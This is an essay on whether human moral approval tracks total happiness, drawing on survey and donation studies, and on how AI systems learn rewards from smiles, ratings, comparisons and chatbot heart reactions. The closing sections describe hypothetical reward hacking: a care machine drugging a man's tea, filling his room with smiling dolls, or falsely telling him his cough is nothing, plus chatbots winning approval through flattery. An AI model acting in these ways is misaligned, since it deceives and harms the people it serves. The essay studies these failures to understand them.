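Luck is another problem for the hypothesis. Suppose two drivers look at their phones for the same few seconds on similar streets. One gets home safely and the other hits a child. Looking at the phone had the same expected consequences in both cases, so a spectator whose approval followed expected consequences would blame the drivers equally. Anyone who blames the second driver more is judging the decision by its result, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias.

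People judge intentions as well as results, though. Awad and colleagues note that most people think an accidental wrong is less bad than an intentional one, although the distinction matters less in some cultures and disappears in some small-scale societies. Where it disappears, two people who cause the same harm get the same judgement even if one could not have expected it. Such judgements still depend on consequences, but on actual ones, whereas psychological utilitarianism is about expected ones.

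### Whether people count everyone equally

The trolley problems provide very little evidence about the second prediction, because the people on the tracks are all strangers. A spectator could want to save five strangers rather than one and still think her neighbours matter more than foreigners.

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, therefore measured willingness to sacrifice people separately from impartial concern for people. They started with 94 statements from the philosophical literature, asked 11 moral philosophers to comment on them, and tested a revised list of 77 on 960 American adults. The final questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, kept nine statements, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

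Four of the statements measure "instrumental harm", the willingness to harm innocent people for a greater good. One is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person if this is necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. The other five measure "impartial beneficence". One of these is that people should care equally about everybody on the planet and not favour those close to them.

Among the 960 adults, agreement with the statements on impartial beneficence had almost no relationship to agreement with those on instrumental harm (a correlation of 0.04). In a second sample of 282, the correlation was 0.14. If people's moral views came from a single tendency to add up happiness, those who agreed with one set of statements should usually agree with the other. People who scored high on impartial beneficence tended to have more empathic concern and to identify more with humanity as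 a whole, while those who scored high on instrumental harm tended to have less of both and more psychopathic traits.

The two sets of views did correlate, at 0.75, among 81 people with training in moral philosophy. Kahane and colleagues deliberately recruited from both utilitarian and anti-utilitarian institutions, and mixing two opposed groups tends to raise a correlation, so the result doesn't by itself show that philosophy teaches people to be consistent. The relationship was also about as strong among graduate students as among more senior philosophers, so any effect of training would have to come early.

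The low correlations in the general public count against the idea that ordinary people have a utilitarian outlook to a greater or lesser degree. But they describe differences between people. Each person's approval could still rise with total happiness, even if the people who care most about strangers aren't the most willing to sacrifice somebody.

Only 39% of the first sample and 35% of the second scored above the midpoint on impartial beneficence, and about a quarter did so on instrumental harm. About one person in twenty scored 5 or higher on the scale as a whole.

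These figures probably exaggerate how partial people's approval is. Three of the five statements on impartial beneficence are about a duty to make sacrifices, such as giving up a leg to save someone's life. Caviola and Greene point out that people tend to see large sacrifices for others as good but not required. Someone who admires a kidney donor but doesn't think everyone must donate will disagree with the statement about kidneys, even though her approval of the donation may follow its effect on happiness quite well.

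More recent work supports the distinction between the two traits, with some complications. Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues (2025), in *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, confirmed it among 378 German speakers surveyed in 2019. They also found lower impartial beneficence in a second sample of 348 people, surveyed after the Covid-19 pandemic. These were different people, so the difference may reflect who took part rather than a change in views. Translations into some other languages have not produced the same two groups of statements, and in a Turkish study, the usual relationship with empathy was reversed.

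Much other evidence shows that people favour their own group. Caviola and Greene report that this preference begins early in childhood, that other primates share it, and that people feel more obliged to rescue a child drowning in front of them than one in a distant poor country. Culture affects how strong the preference is. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* reports that people who feel part of humanity as a whole make less of a moral distinction between people close to them and people far away.

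Favouritism can enter a spectator's approval in two ways. A French spectator might care more about French children than about Japanese ones. Or she might care about all children equally but approve of both French and Japanese parents putting their own children first. Only the first is a bias in her own concern for people. In the second case, she resembles Hume's spectator, who judges parents by how they treat their families. Either kind of favouritism could lead someone to disagree with the statement about caring for everyone equally.

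### One child, two children, eight children

The third prediction is that approval grows with the number of people an act helps. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) tested whether feelings and donations grow with the number of people in need, and found that both could fall as soon as there was a second person.

In the first study, 208 Swedish students read about a poor girl called Rokia, a poor boy called Moussa, or both. Those who read about one child said they would give 37.7 kronor on average. Those who read about both said they would give 26.3, and felt less positive about giving. When another 168 students had the chance to give away real money, the difference was much smaller, at 24.5 against 21.5 kronor, and was statistically significant only on a test that looks for a difference in one direction.

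Another experiment suggests that the number of children isn't the whole explanation. Students said they would give 31.8 kronor to a single child and 20.0 to eight unrelated children, each shown in their own photograph. When the same eight appeared in one photograph as a family, students said they would give 32.1. These amounts are imprecise because the experiment had only 131 students across five conditions, but the pattern suggests that people respond to how easily they can picture the victims as a unit. Even so, the students would give about the same amount to help eight children in a family as to help one child.

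Donations are an indirect measure of moral approval. People can have an opinion without wanting to pay for it, as Hume said about the badly designed house. A student might think it much better to help eight children than one and still decide she can spare only 20 kronor.

The finding also doesn't hold everywhere. In *Compassion for all*, Meier (2023) found that real online donations contradict compassion fade. In a summary of this research for charities, Vuković (2025) suggests that the difference depends on whether donors can compare requests. A single beneficiary attracts more money when donors see only one request, but when they see several side by side, requests with around five or six beneficiaries tend to do better.

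Many psychologists have believed a related claim, that people give more to an identified victim, with a name and a face, than to anonymous or statistical ones. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a well-known 2007 experiment on this claim. Maier and colleagues published that attempt in 2024 and found no effect. Their estimate implies that identifying the victim explained at most about 0.3% of the variation in responses. This is a reason to be careful with small experiments on charity, though it doesn't refute compassion fade, which is about how many victims there are.

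The number of lives at stake affects people's considered judgements. *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* reports that people were more willing to sacrifice one person when this would save more lives, and more likely to advise others to do so. This was true in both the trolley and footbridge dilemmas.

Approval doesn't always follow total happiness, however. Caviola and Greene report that people may prefer a world of 1,000 maximally happy people to one of 100,000 people who are half as happy, although the second contains 50 times as much happiness. People focus less on the average when they think more carefully, so reflection seems to bring their judgements closer to the sum, at least on this question.

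### The best available option

The fourth prediction can fail even if the other three are true. Someone might agree that one charity would do more good than another and still think it perfectly fine to choose the less effective one.

According to Caviola and Greene, most people want to give to a charity that appeals to them, even when they know another would achieve more per dollar. They also consider it acceptable, and sometimes praiseworthy, to give by personal preference. This second finding is stronger evidence against psychological utilitarianism than the donations themselves, because it concerns what people approve of and not just what they do.

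Spectators may even disapprove of someone who tries to do the most good. Many find it cold or unfair to let two people die to save three others. People often prefer to avoid such choices by splitting their donations between several causes, even if this helps fewer people.

People also have trouble working out which option is best. In the last of the experiments on compassion fade, 559 American students imagined that a train was leaking a toxic chemical and chose between two plans:

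- Plan A had an even chance of 60 deaths or 40 deaths, so the expected number of deaths was 50.
- Plan B had an even chance of 150 deaths or none, so the expected number was 75.

Close to half chose Plan B, and many said they liked the possibility that nobody would die. For a second group, the good outcome of Plan B included the death of one named engineer who would help with the clean-up. This raised the expected number of deaths only from 75 to 75.5, but the share choosing Plan B dropped to 34%.

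A common attitude to risk could explain the first result. The second is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, since a difference of half an expected death changed more minds than a difference of 25 had. One student explained that a specific death made the case seem too real. But the students may also have been reacting to the loss of any chance that nobody would die, since the named engineer's death was certain.

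### What shows on a face

The most relevant of these experiments for a machine that learns from expressions is by Västfjäll and colleagues. They attached sensors to the faces of 107 students to record activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling and the brow muscle used for frowning. The students looked at pictures of one, two or eight children in need and decided how much to give.

Activity in the smiling muscle was highest for one child, at 0.41 on a standardised scale, and fell to 0.12 for two and 0.09 for eight. Donations fell too, but only from 24.9 to 23.4 and then 21.3 kronor. The frowning muscle showed no reliable trend. If a program used smiles to measure how good it is to help, it would rank helping one child far above helping eight.

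Smiling also predicted giving less well as the number of children grew. The correlation between the two was 0.44 for one child, 0.26 for two, and 0.16 for eight, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. It also isn't clear whether the students smiled out of compassion for the children or because they enjoyed the thought of being generous.

Brain activity shows a similar pattern. According to UK Fundraising's *Brain study reveals what limits our compassion for large-scale and overseas crises*, researchers scanned British volunteers as they read 200 headlines about real events that put people at risk. The volunteers' brain responses broadly decreased as the number of people rose. Their responses did grow with the sums when their own money was at risk in a prize draw, so their brains could register larger amounts.

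Feelings and judgements also differ in other ways. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, studied 46 moral dilemmas that varied in four ways: whether the killer used physical force, whether he benefited himself, whether he intended the death, and whether the victim would have died anyway. All four affected people's moral judgements, but it was mainly the first three that affected how emotionally aroused people felt. The fourth matters a great deal to a utilitarian, because killing someone who is about to die anyway destroys far less happiness than killing someone who would have lived. A record of people's arousal might therefore miss a consideration they use when judging.

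In the evidence about numbers, feelings and judgements differ fairly clearly. Feelings stay flat or decline as more people need help, while judgements can follow the numbers if people have a reason to compare them. But judgements are not always utilitarian, since omission bias, the usual response to the footbridge case, and approval of giving to a favourite charity all appear in what people say they think.

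### What survives, and the appeal to general rules

The strict version of psychological utilitarianism fails on all four predictions, most obviously on equal concern and choosing the best option, because many people reject these even as ideals. The loose version does better. Most people approve of more happiness and less suffering when nothing else is at stake, they accept serious harm in some cases to prevent greater harm, and on reflection they usually think it better to save more lives. Expected happiness is therefore one important influence on approval among several.

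Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that approval follows happiness through general rules rather than case by case. Hume thought that we associate an act with its usual effects, and the theory of model-free learning describes how a brain might do this. Pushing people off bridges almost always makes the world worse. A spectator who has learned to hate violence will still hate it in a story where it saves four lives overall, just as someone afraid of snakes may flinch at a rubber one. Caviola and Greene similarly regard the aversion to pushing as generally good because violence is nearly always bad.

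This explains some of the evidence well. People learn about violence mostly from cases in which someone uses their hands, so it makes sense that pushing someone seems worse than dropping them through a trapdoor. People might also approve of parents who put their own children first because they have learned a rule that usually works, since parents know what their children need and are there to provide it.

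Other findings are much harder to explain in this way. No useful general rule would lead people to give less to eight children than to one, or to give more to the eight if they are siblings. A defender could call these failures of attention rather than moral views. That seems reasonable for a student who never compared the two cases, but less so for people who want a wrongdoer to suffer even when nobody will benefit, which Caviola and Greene also report. Punishment may usually deter people, so a useful rule could explain this too, but by now the defender is choosing a rule to fit each result.

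To make the reply testable, its defenders would have to say in advance which rules people have learned and what would change them. If approval follows the usual effects of a kind of act, it should change when those effects change. Awad and colleagues mention that acceptance of sacrifice in cases like the footbridge has risen steadily over the last few decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. There is no reason to think that pushing people off bridges has become more useful in that time, so a defender would need to find some other change in what younger people have learned about harm.

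## How machines learn from human reactions

If approval doesn't follow the sum of happiness, a program that learns from approval won't follow it either. But programmers can collect other reactions instead, such as smiles, ratings, choices or clicks. Which reactions they collect and how they turn them into numbers both affect what the machine learns.

### Hibbard's proposal

One early proposal was to use signs of happiness. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that no set of laws could control machines far more intelligent than people. The best-known such laws are those of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, the first of which was that a robot may not injure a human being. Hibbard thought laws are always ambiguous and worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer" looking for loopholes, so he wanted to give machines suitable emotions instead.

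His design relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually does more of what earned high rewards. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result permanently into a more intelligent machine, to give it positive rewards when people are happy and negative rewards when they are unhappy. Engineers now call the product of the first stage a reward model, which is a trained function that scores outcomes or behaviour. A learning system then tries to raise that score.

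Hibbard also wanted the machine to predict future happiness. Otherwise it would have no reason to give a child an unpleasant medicine, since the child's face would look happier without it.

The machine is supposed to learn from the people affected by an event, but a face doesn't show what the person is reacting to. If a crowd laughs when a man slips on the ice, the machine records many happy faces and one unhappy one, although the people laughing are reacting to someone else's fall.

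Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard rejected the objection, but in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) he conceded that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy.

### Why Hibbard rejected the average

Hibbard didn't want the machine to maximise a single number such as average happiness, because this could reward it for causing the deaths of unhappy people. Under Policy A, from the example at the start, five people are at +2 and the sixth is at −6, so the average is about 0.67. If the sixth person dies, the average among the survivors rises to 2. The sum also rises, from 4 to 10. Using the sum instead of the average would give extra protection only to people who are above zero but below the average.

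Hibbard's alternative was the love of a mother who "values each child and focuses her energy where it is needed". *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* repeats the proposal and adds that machines would have to learn to balance conflicts of interest between people. The first machines would learn most of what they know from humans, so Hibbard wanted their teachers to be sane people with good will towards others. The machines' values would then come partly from their teachers and not only from the happiness the machines detect.

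The mother's priorities are also a moral position. Suppose an hour of her time would cheer up her unhappiest child a little or another of her children a lot. Someone who wants the most happiness overall would tell her to spend the hour with the second child. She can disagree without being wrong about how either child feels.

Hibbard later wrote this kind of choice out as equations in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which replaces smiles with ratings. The machine learns a model of each person, lets the modelled person explore a simulated future, and asks them to rate it between 0 and 1. Hibbard counts dead people as a rating of 0, because omitting them could again reward the machine for the deaths of people who give low ratings.

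He considers three ways to combine the ratings. The machine could take the average, or it could take the lowest rating, an idea he gets from the philosopher John Rawls. As a compromise, he proposes averaging the ratings after applying a function that makes a gain count for more when the rating is low. Suppose five people would rate Policy A at 0.64 and the sixth would rate it at 0.01, while all six would rate Policy B at 0.49.

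| How the machine combines the ratings | Policy A | Policy B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.535 | 0.490 | A |
| Lowest rating | 0.010 | 0.490 | B |
| Average of the square roots | 0.683 | 0.700 | B |
| Average of the ratings to the power of 0.9 | 0.560 | 0.526 | A |

The last two rows are versions of Hibbard's compromise. Someone who accepts the compromise still has to decide how much extra weight to give the badly off, which the ratings don't determine.

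Hibbard's reasons for the compromise are partly political. Democracies give extra help to their worst-off citizens but don't ignore everyone else. The lowest-rating rule also has a technical problem. If one person is inconsolable whatever happens, the machine can't raise the lowest rating, so the rule gives it no reason to help anybody.

The rating scale is a moral choice too. Hibbard compares limiting each person's ratings to between 0 and 1 to giving each person one vote, and he admits that there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's ratings. Someone facing torture and someone facing a dull job can both rate their worst prospect 0, and the machine will treat the two as equally bad.

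Moving from smiles to ratings also changes whose reactions the machine learns from. Hibbard says people may base their ratings on self-interest or concern for others, so the average rating mixes evidence about welfare with evidence about moral approval.

### Scores from comparisons

People find it hard to use a rating scale consistently, so many systems learn from choices between two options instead. The usual method gives each option a score, r, and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often people choose one option over the other:

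P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

Here P(B over A) is the probability that a person chooses B over A, and exp(x) means about 2.718 raised to the power of x. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. It approaches 1 as B's score rises further above A's, and 0 as it falls further below.

To find the scores from the choices, we can rearrange the formula:

r(B) − r(A) = ln(P / (1 − P))

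In the earlier example, 60 of 100 spectators chose B, so the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. A program trained on these choices starts with arbitrary scores and adjusts them until its predicted probabilities match the choices as closely as possible.

Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 10 and 10.405 fit the choices perfectly, just as 0 and 0.405 do. A score of 0 therefore doesn't mean a neutral outcome here, although it did in the original example.

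The difference in scores also reflects how often people prefer one option, not how much the choice matters to them. Suppose 95 of 100 people find one office chair slightly more comfortable than another. The difference between the chairs' scores is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. That is seven times the difference between the two policies, even though one of the policies ruins somebody's life.

The scores don't record people's reasons either. The difference is 0.405 whether 60 spectators firmly support B and 40 firmly support A, or all 100 are undecided and each would choose B six times out of ten.

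This matters when the program has to score an option that nobody has judged. Suppose Policy C puts five people at +7 and the sixth at +1. If the spectators who chose B did so because nobody should have a life below zero, they will probably prefer C to B, since everyone is better off under C. If they chose B because they dislike large gaps between people, they may still prefer B. The 100 choices between A and B fit both explanations, so the program's score for C will depend on which features of A and B it happened to use.

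More comparisons can help. If the programmers also ask about B and C, they can rule out at least one of these explanations. But somebody has to think of an explanation before anyone can choose a comparison that tests it.

### Reactions to winning and losing money

Hibbard expected that machines would easily learn to recognise happiness. One experiment suggests that it is harder than he thought, at least when people aren't trying to show what they feel. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded 17 people watching a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car.

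Earlier researchers had often asked people to teach a machine by pressing buttons or making faces at it, but Cui and colleagues told participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research and that each person's payment would be proportional to the taxi's earnings. Paying them this way made them care about the points and let the researchers know how good or bad each event was for the person watching.

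Before training a program, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. They watched the recorded faces alongside a version of the game that hid what each object was, and tried to rank the three kinds of object by value. Scores ranged from −1 for a completely reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one, and guessing would average 0. The six averaged 0.21, and only one, who scored 0.57, did significantly better than chance after correcting for testing six people. So the faces contained useful information, but most of the six couldn't extract it reliably.

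The program used software to measure head position and facial movements in each video frame. It combined the frames from shortly before and after each event, because people sometimes anticipate a crash or react late. A neural network learned from these measurements to predict whether the taxi had just gained 6 points, lost 1 or lost 5. It ranked the objects significantly better than chance on recordings that the researchers had kept out of training.

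In a live test with ten new observers, the program used their faces to work out what the taxi should do. The taxi did better than a randomly moving one in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, the program ended up favouring a set of values that would produce the best possible driving. Cui and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary. They also used the reactions of 14 of the original participants to rank eight recordings of a robot sorting rubbish, and the combined ranking correlated with the true one at 0.70.

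These reactions come from affected people, because the participants gain or lose money with every event. But the program learns to predict the points, not the feelings. If the taxi earned 6 points for running over a pedestrian, many participants would look horrified, but the researchers' label would still be +6. The program would then learn that a horrified face can signal a high reward. Cui and colleagues avoid such cases by choosing a task in which the participants' financial interest is almost the only thing at stake.

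The same design therefore can't provide evidence about moral approval. To get that evidence, a researcher would have to stop paying people according to the result, but would then no longer know each event's value.

### What viewers feel and what they think is pleasant

In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) asked people directly what they felt. They collected 61,046 videos, averaging 14 seconds each, and removed the sound so that music wouldn't influence the answers. Paid workers watched each video, chose the emotions it evoked most strongly from a list of 27, and rated the intensity of each from 1 to 10. About 13 people judged each video.

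A frightening video may not frighten everyone, so the researchers kept the disagreement between viewers and wanted models to predict the range of reactions. They trained models on 50,000 of the videos and tested them on the rest. Models built mainly to recognise objects and actions could predict viewers' feelings with what Mazeika and colleagues call "surprising reliability". Their main test is lenient, though, because a model passes if the emotion it ranks first is among the viewers' three strongest.

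A second dataset contains 26,670 videos that people ranked by pleasantness. A model learns from these comparisons to give each video a continuous score, so it can rank one frightening video below another instead of labelling both as unpleasant.

Mazeika and colleagues treat pleasantness as a measure of wellbeing, citing the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick in support. This makes sense if the question is how a video affects the viewer. A recommendation system that maximises viewing time may show people things that make them angry or envious, because these hold their attention. A system that used a model of how viewers feel could make better recommendations.

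But the viewer is also a spectator of whatever happens in the video. In one of the researchers' examples, the viewers' emotions include amusement at 79% and "empathic pain" at 7%. A viewer's amusement is evidence that she enjoyed watching, but not that things went well for the people on the screen. Nor is it moral approval, since people can laugh at something they think nobody should have done. If a programmer uses the pleasantness score to decide which events a robot should bring about, the robot will favour events that people enjoy watching.

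The utilitarianism task in ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, uses short written situations instead of videos. Raters consider how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. These ratings are closer to a measure of welfare, but they are a spectator's estimates, not reports from the person affected. A rater who has never lost a job may underestimate how bad it is, and a model that learns from many such raters will learn the same mistake.

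The task's data also can't support everything its name implies, because they rank situations for only one person at a time. Such a ranking doesn't determine how to weigh one person's bad situation against another's good one.

Paid raters aren't a representative sample of humanity. Mazeika and colleagues warn that their data may not reflect responses across cultures, and they discourage using it in deployed systems.

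### Hearts and simulated users

Companies that run chatbots can collect reactions from ordinary use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how likely a user is to respond to a chatbot's message with a "Love Reaction". It needs only a record of which messages received the reaction, whereas the comparison method needs two replies to the same message.

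The engineers tested the model on ten past updates to the chatbot, comparing the rate of Love Reactions it predicted for each update with the rate among real users. The correlation was 0.95, which is unlikely to be a coincidence even with only ten updates. This shows that the model can predict which version of the chatbot will receive more reactions, though it may be much less accurate about an individual message.

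Love Reactions also correlated with long-term use of the chatbot, so the engineers used them as a measure of satisfaction. But Love Reactions are rare, so their absence doesn't mean much. Someone who gets a clear answer to a tax question may close the window without reacting. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the score mainly captures positive tone and would give it too much weight if used alone. The engineers therefore combine it with separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety. Without these checks, a chatbot could earn more Love Reactions through flattery.

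A chatbot's message affects the user who receives it, but it may also affect other people. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she was right to stop speaking to her brother, and it says yes. She might send a heart because she feels better, or because she thinks the advice is fair to both of them. The engineers get the same data either way. Her brother doesn't get to react, and the heart doesn't show whether the advice was good for him.

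*RLVER*, a training method from 2025, replaces the human user with a simulated one, whose emotions serve as the reward. Engineers can then train a chatbot on many conversations without waiting for people to react. The reward is a prediction of how an affected person would feel. If the simulated user cheers up whenever someone offers sympathy, the chatbot will learn to offer sympathy, even if real people would rather have practical help. More training can't correct this mistake, because the reward includes no real person's reactions.

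### What a record of preferences leaves out

All these methods turn reactions into scores without representing what caused the reactions. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that this is a mistake in any system meant to learn human values and act on them. Economists can treat a preference as a black box that takes in a situation and produces a choice. That is enough to predict many choices, but Sotala thinks it is not enough to find out what people value.

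One of his examples is a psychological test in which a child sees a tray with two treats and another with five. The child gets the treats from the tray they *don't* point to. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five, even though they understand the rule. A program that learned only from their choices would infer that they prefer fewer treats.

In another example, American law used to hold that a landowner also owned the space above the land, to an indefinite height. Under that rule, every aeroplane flight would have been a trespass. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because it took away very little that landowners cared about and made air travel possible. Reaching this conclusion requires knowing why people favoured unlimited ownership, not just that they did.

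Sotala therefore defines human values as concepts that the brain has come to associate with reward. Someone who has often felt safe and welcome at home comes to feel positively about the concept of home, and then values it for its own sake. On this view, a feeling is part of how the brain stores its expectations of future reward. Feelings also depend on context, so a familiar street can seem threatening to someone walking down it alone at night.

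A system based on this definition would first learn what a particular person finds rewarding, including food, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then work out which concepts that person associates with good or bad feelings, and use those concepts to rank possible outcomes. If it was unsure about an outcome, it could estimate how rewarding the person would find living in it.

This has a clear advantage over learning only from choices. A system that has learned that landowners value privacy and the use of their fields can predict that they will object to a plane at 10 metres but not to one at 10,000. But the designers still have to decide whether the system should learn what people want or what they like, and facts about the brain don't settle that. Sotala notes that people can want something without liking it, as with some compulsions. He concentrates on liking because it seems to him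 closer to what truly matters to people. He calls this a preliminary conjecture, and it is also partly normative.

Sotala also acknowledges that his account mostly leaves out slower, less emotional reasoning, so it wouldn't have predicted that less emotional people tend to give more "utilitarian" answers to moral dilemmas. The account isn't specific enough yet to make new predictions. It describes what a value learner should look for, but no one could build one from the definition alone.

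### Inferring how much people care about one another

In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) offer a more precise model of how children learn to balance different people's interests after seeing only a few examples. They suggest that a child infers how much adults care about different people, rather than just copying what the adults do.

In the model, a person's overall utility has two parts:

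U = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × (weighted sum of other people's welfare)

γ is between 0 and 1. Someone with a γ of 0 cares only about herself. Each other person also has a weight, which depends on their relationship to her. She may give weight to someone as a relative, a member of her group, a person who has cooperated with her or her community, or simply a human being. Welfare can include things other than pleasure, such as knowledge or liberty.

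People in the model usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher expected utility. The rule for two options is the comparison formula with one more number, β, which multiplies the difference in utility. When β is 0, people choose at random. When it is 1, the rule is the same as the comparison formula. When it is very large, people almost always choose the better option by their own standards.

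This additional number makes 60 votes out of 100 harder to interpret. The difference in utility is 0.405 if β is 1, but 4.05 if β is 0.1. A small difference that people judge carefully and a large difference that they judge carelessly can produce the same votes.

The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer people's weights from their choices. It starts with a range of possible weights, calculates how likely the observed choices would be under each set, and assigns more probability to the sets that make those choices more likely. It also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights. If it infers that several members care a lot about their relatives, it predicts that the next member will too.

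Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in simulations with 20 artificial people in two groups. The learner mostly saw decisions by its relatives and its own group, as children do. It quickly inferred their weights but remained uncertain about the other group even after hundreds of observations. The simulations show that this inference is possible, but they don't show that children make it. They also suggest that a machine whose data come mostly from one population may remain uncertain about others.

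The model shows why people choose something better than a simple score does, but only if it can represent the reason. Suppose the policies don't affect the hundred spectators, γ and β are both 1, and the spectators give all six people a weight of 1. Policy A then has a utility of 4 and Policy B has 3, so the model predicts only about 27 votes for B. It predicts 60 votes if we keep the sixth person's weight at 1 and lower the weight of each of the other five to about 0.81. According to the model, then, the spectators care more about the sixth person than about the others.

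The spectators might favour the sixth person, for example because that person belongs to their group, or they might have no favourites and want to protect whoever is worst off. The basic model has no term for the second motive, so it represents concern for the worst-off person as partiality towards the sixth person.

We can test the two explanations by changing who loses, so that one of the other five is at −6 and the sixth person is at +2. Spectators who protect whoever is worst off will choose B as often as before. With the weights the model inferred, votes for B should fall from 60 to about 25.

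Inferring other people's values also differs from adopting them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two ways in which learners acquire values of their own. They move towards the values of people they care about, and they adjust their principles to fit their feelings about particular individuals. Through the second process, a woman who befriends a member of a group she dislikes may come to care more about the whole group. This process can produce moral change, whereas the first mostly averages the values a society already has. A machine that only infers people's weights does neither, so its designers have to decide whether it should adopt any of those weights and, if so, whose.

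### Sympathy and approval as rewards

The weights in that model describe how much people care about each other, but not what makes them care. In posts from 2025, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, explains why he thinks they do: the human brain has built-in social rewards, much as it has built-in rewards for eating. One, which he calls sympathy reward, makes it rewarding to think that someone we care about is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. Another, approval reward, comes from thinking that other people regard us favourably.

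Sympathy and the desire to avoid disapproval can favour different actions. Suppose a man's friend is about to open a restaurant that will almost certainly fail. Sympathy for how the friend will feel in a year gives the man a reason to warn him. But the warning will annoy the friend, and the man may want to stay quiet to avoid his disapproval.

Hibbard's machine has something like the first reward, because its reward depends on whether people are happy. A chatbot that learns from hearts has something closer to the second, because its reward depends on how people respond to what it just said. Neither is quite the same as the human version, because the man can care about his friend without seeing his face, and can feel ashamed of having said nothing even if his friend never finds out that he knew.

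Approval reward is compatible with Harman's point that decent people don't act in order to win approval, because a reward can train a desire without being the object of that desire. Someone who began telling the truth because her parents praised her may now want to be honest, and may take pride in it even when nobody is watching. This is close to Adam Smith's account of conscience.

The distinction also affects what an observer can infer from generosity. Suppose a woman gives £100 to a hospital when her colleagues are watching and £40 when she is alone. A program that had data only on the public gift and attributed it all to concern for the patients would overestimate how much she cares about them. The private gift is better evidence but not a pure measure of sympathy, because she may still be imagining what her colleagues would think.

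## What happens when a system acts to produce the reactions it learned from

A program that only predicts people's reactions doesn't change those people. Hibbard's machine would also act, and so does a chatbot trained on heart reactions. Training makes such a system do more of whatever raises its score, which may include things that nobody had in mind when they collected the reactions.

### Three ways to score well and do harm

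Suppose a machine looks after an elderly man with a bad cough and has four options. The scores, from 0 to 10, are invented.

| What the machine does | Smiles it detects | How happy he feels | How highly he rates the machine | How well his life goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes him to a doctor | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Fills his room with smiling dolls | 10 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Slips a euphoric drug into his tea | 8 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
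| Tells him the cough is nothing | 5 | 6 | 9 | 1 |

If a machine is rewarded for each smile it detects, it will fill the room with smiling dolls. Its model treats smiles as happiness, and a better model would correct this mistake.

If its makers replace the smile detector with a perfect model of how the man feels, the machine drugs his tea. The model correctly predicts that this will make him happiest, but it does so by changing him rather than by improving anything in his life. If the makers instead use a perfect model of his ratings, the machine tells him that the cough is nothing, and he is grateful even as his illness gets worse.

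Accurate prediction therefore prevents only the case with the dolls. In the other two cases, the model already predicts exactly what its makers wanted it to predict. More accuracy could even make things worse, since a cruder model might not have found the drug.

The last column includes a normative judgement. Someone who thinks that only pleasure makes a life go well might give the drug a much higher number, as long as it kept working. The false reassurance is less controversial, because the man wants to recover and would take back his rating if he knew the truth.

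### Drugs and mannequins

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about cases like these on public mailing lists in 2003 and 2006, starting with a disagreement over regulation. Hibbard wanted governments to control the values of intelligent machines, because companies would otherwise build machines that pursued profit. Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, worried less about who chose the values than about someone "getting the definitions wrong" and building a machine that didn't do what they expected.

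He soon used Hibbard's definition of happiness as an example. A machine that earned rewards for happy faces, voices and body language could give everyone a euphoric drug, or replace people with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Until the machine was powerful enough to do this, it would appear to work.

Hibbard (2003), replying under the same title, thought that only a crude stimulus-response device would behave this way. An intelligent mind uses a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. It would learn that people are happy when they have loving families, enough food, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappy when they are lonely or addicted to drugs. A baby first loves its mother for simple things such as warmth and milk, but that love grows much richer as the baby learns. Hibbard added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice,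 and that this had never tempted him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

This is a reasonable answer to the idea that the machine would choose whatever produces a smile soonest. But a good model of the world would also include the drug. If the drug produced more lasting happiness than family life does, the model would predict that, and the machine would choose the drug. Hibbard wouldn't drug his wife even then, presumably because he cares about more than the sound of her voice.

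### Tiny smiling faces

In 2006, Yudkowsky asked for comments on a draft chapter that used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes the passage, which defines technical failure as a machine faithfully running code that "does not do what you think it does". Yudkowsky's objection about a galaxy full of tiny smiling faces began by asking whether a neural network that learns to tell smiling people from frowning ones might also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile.

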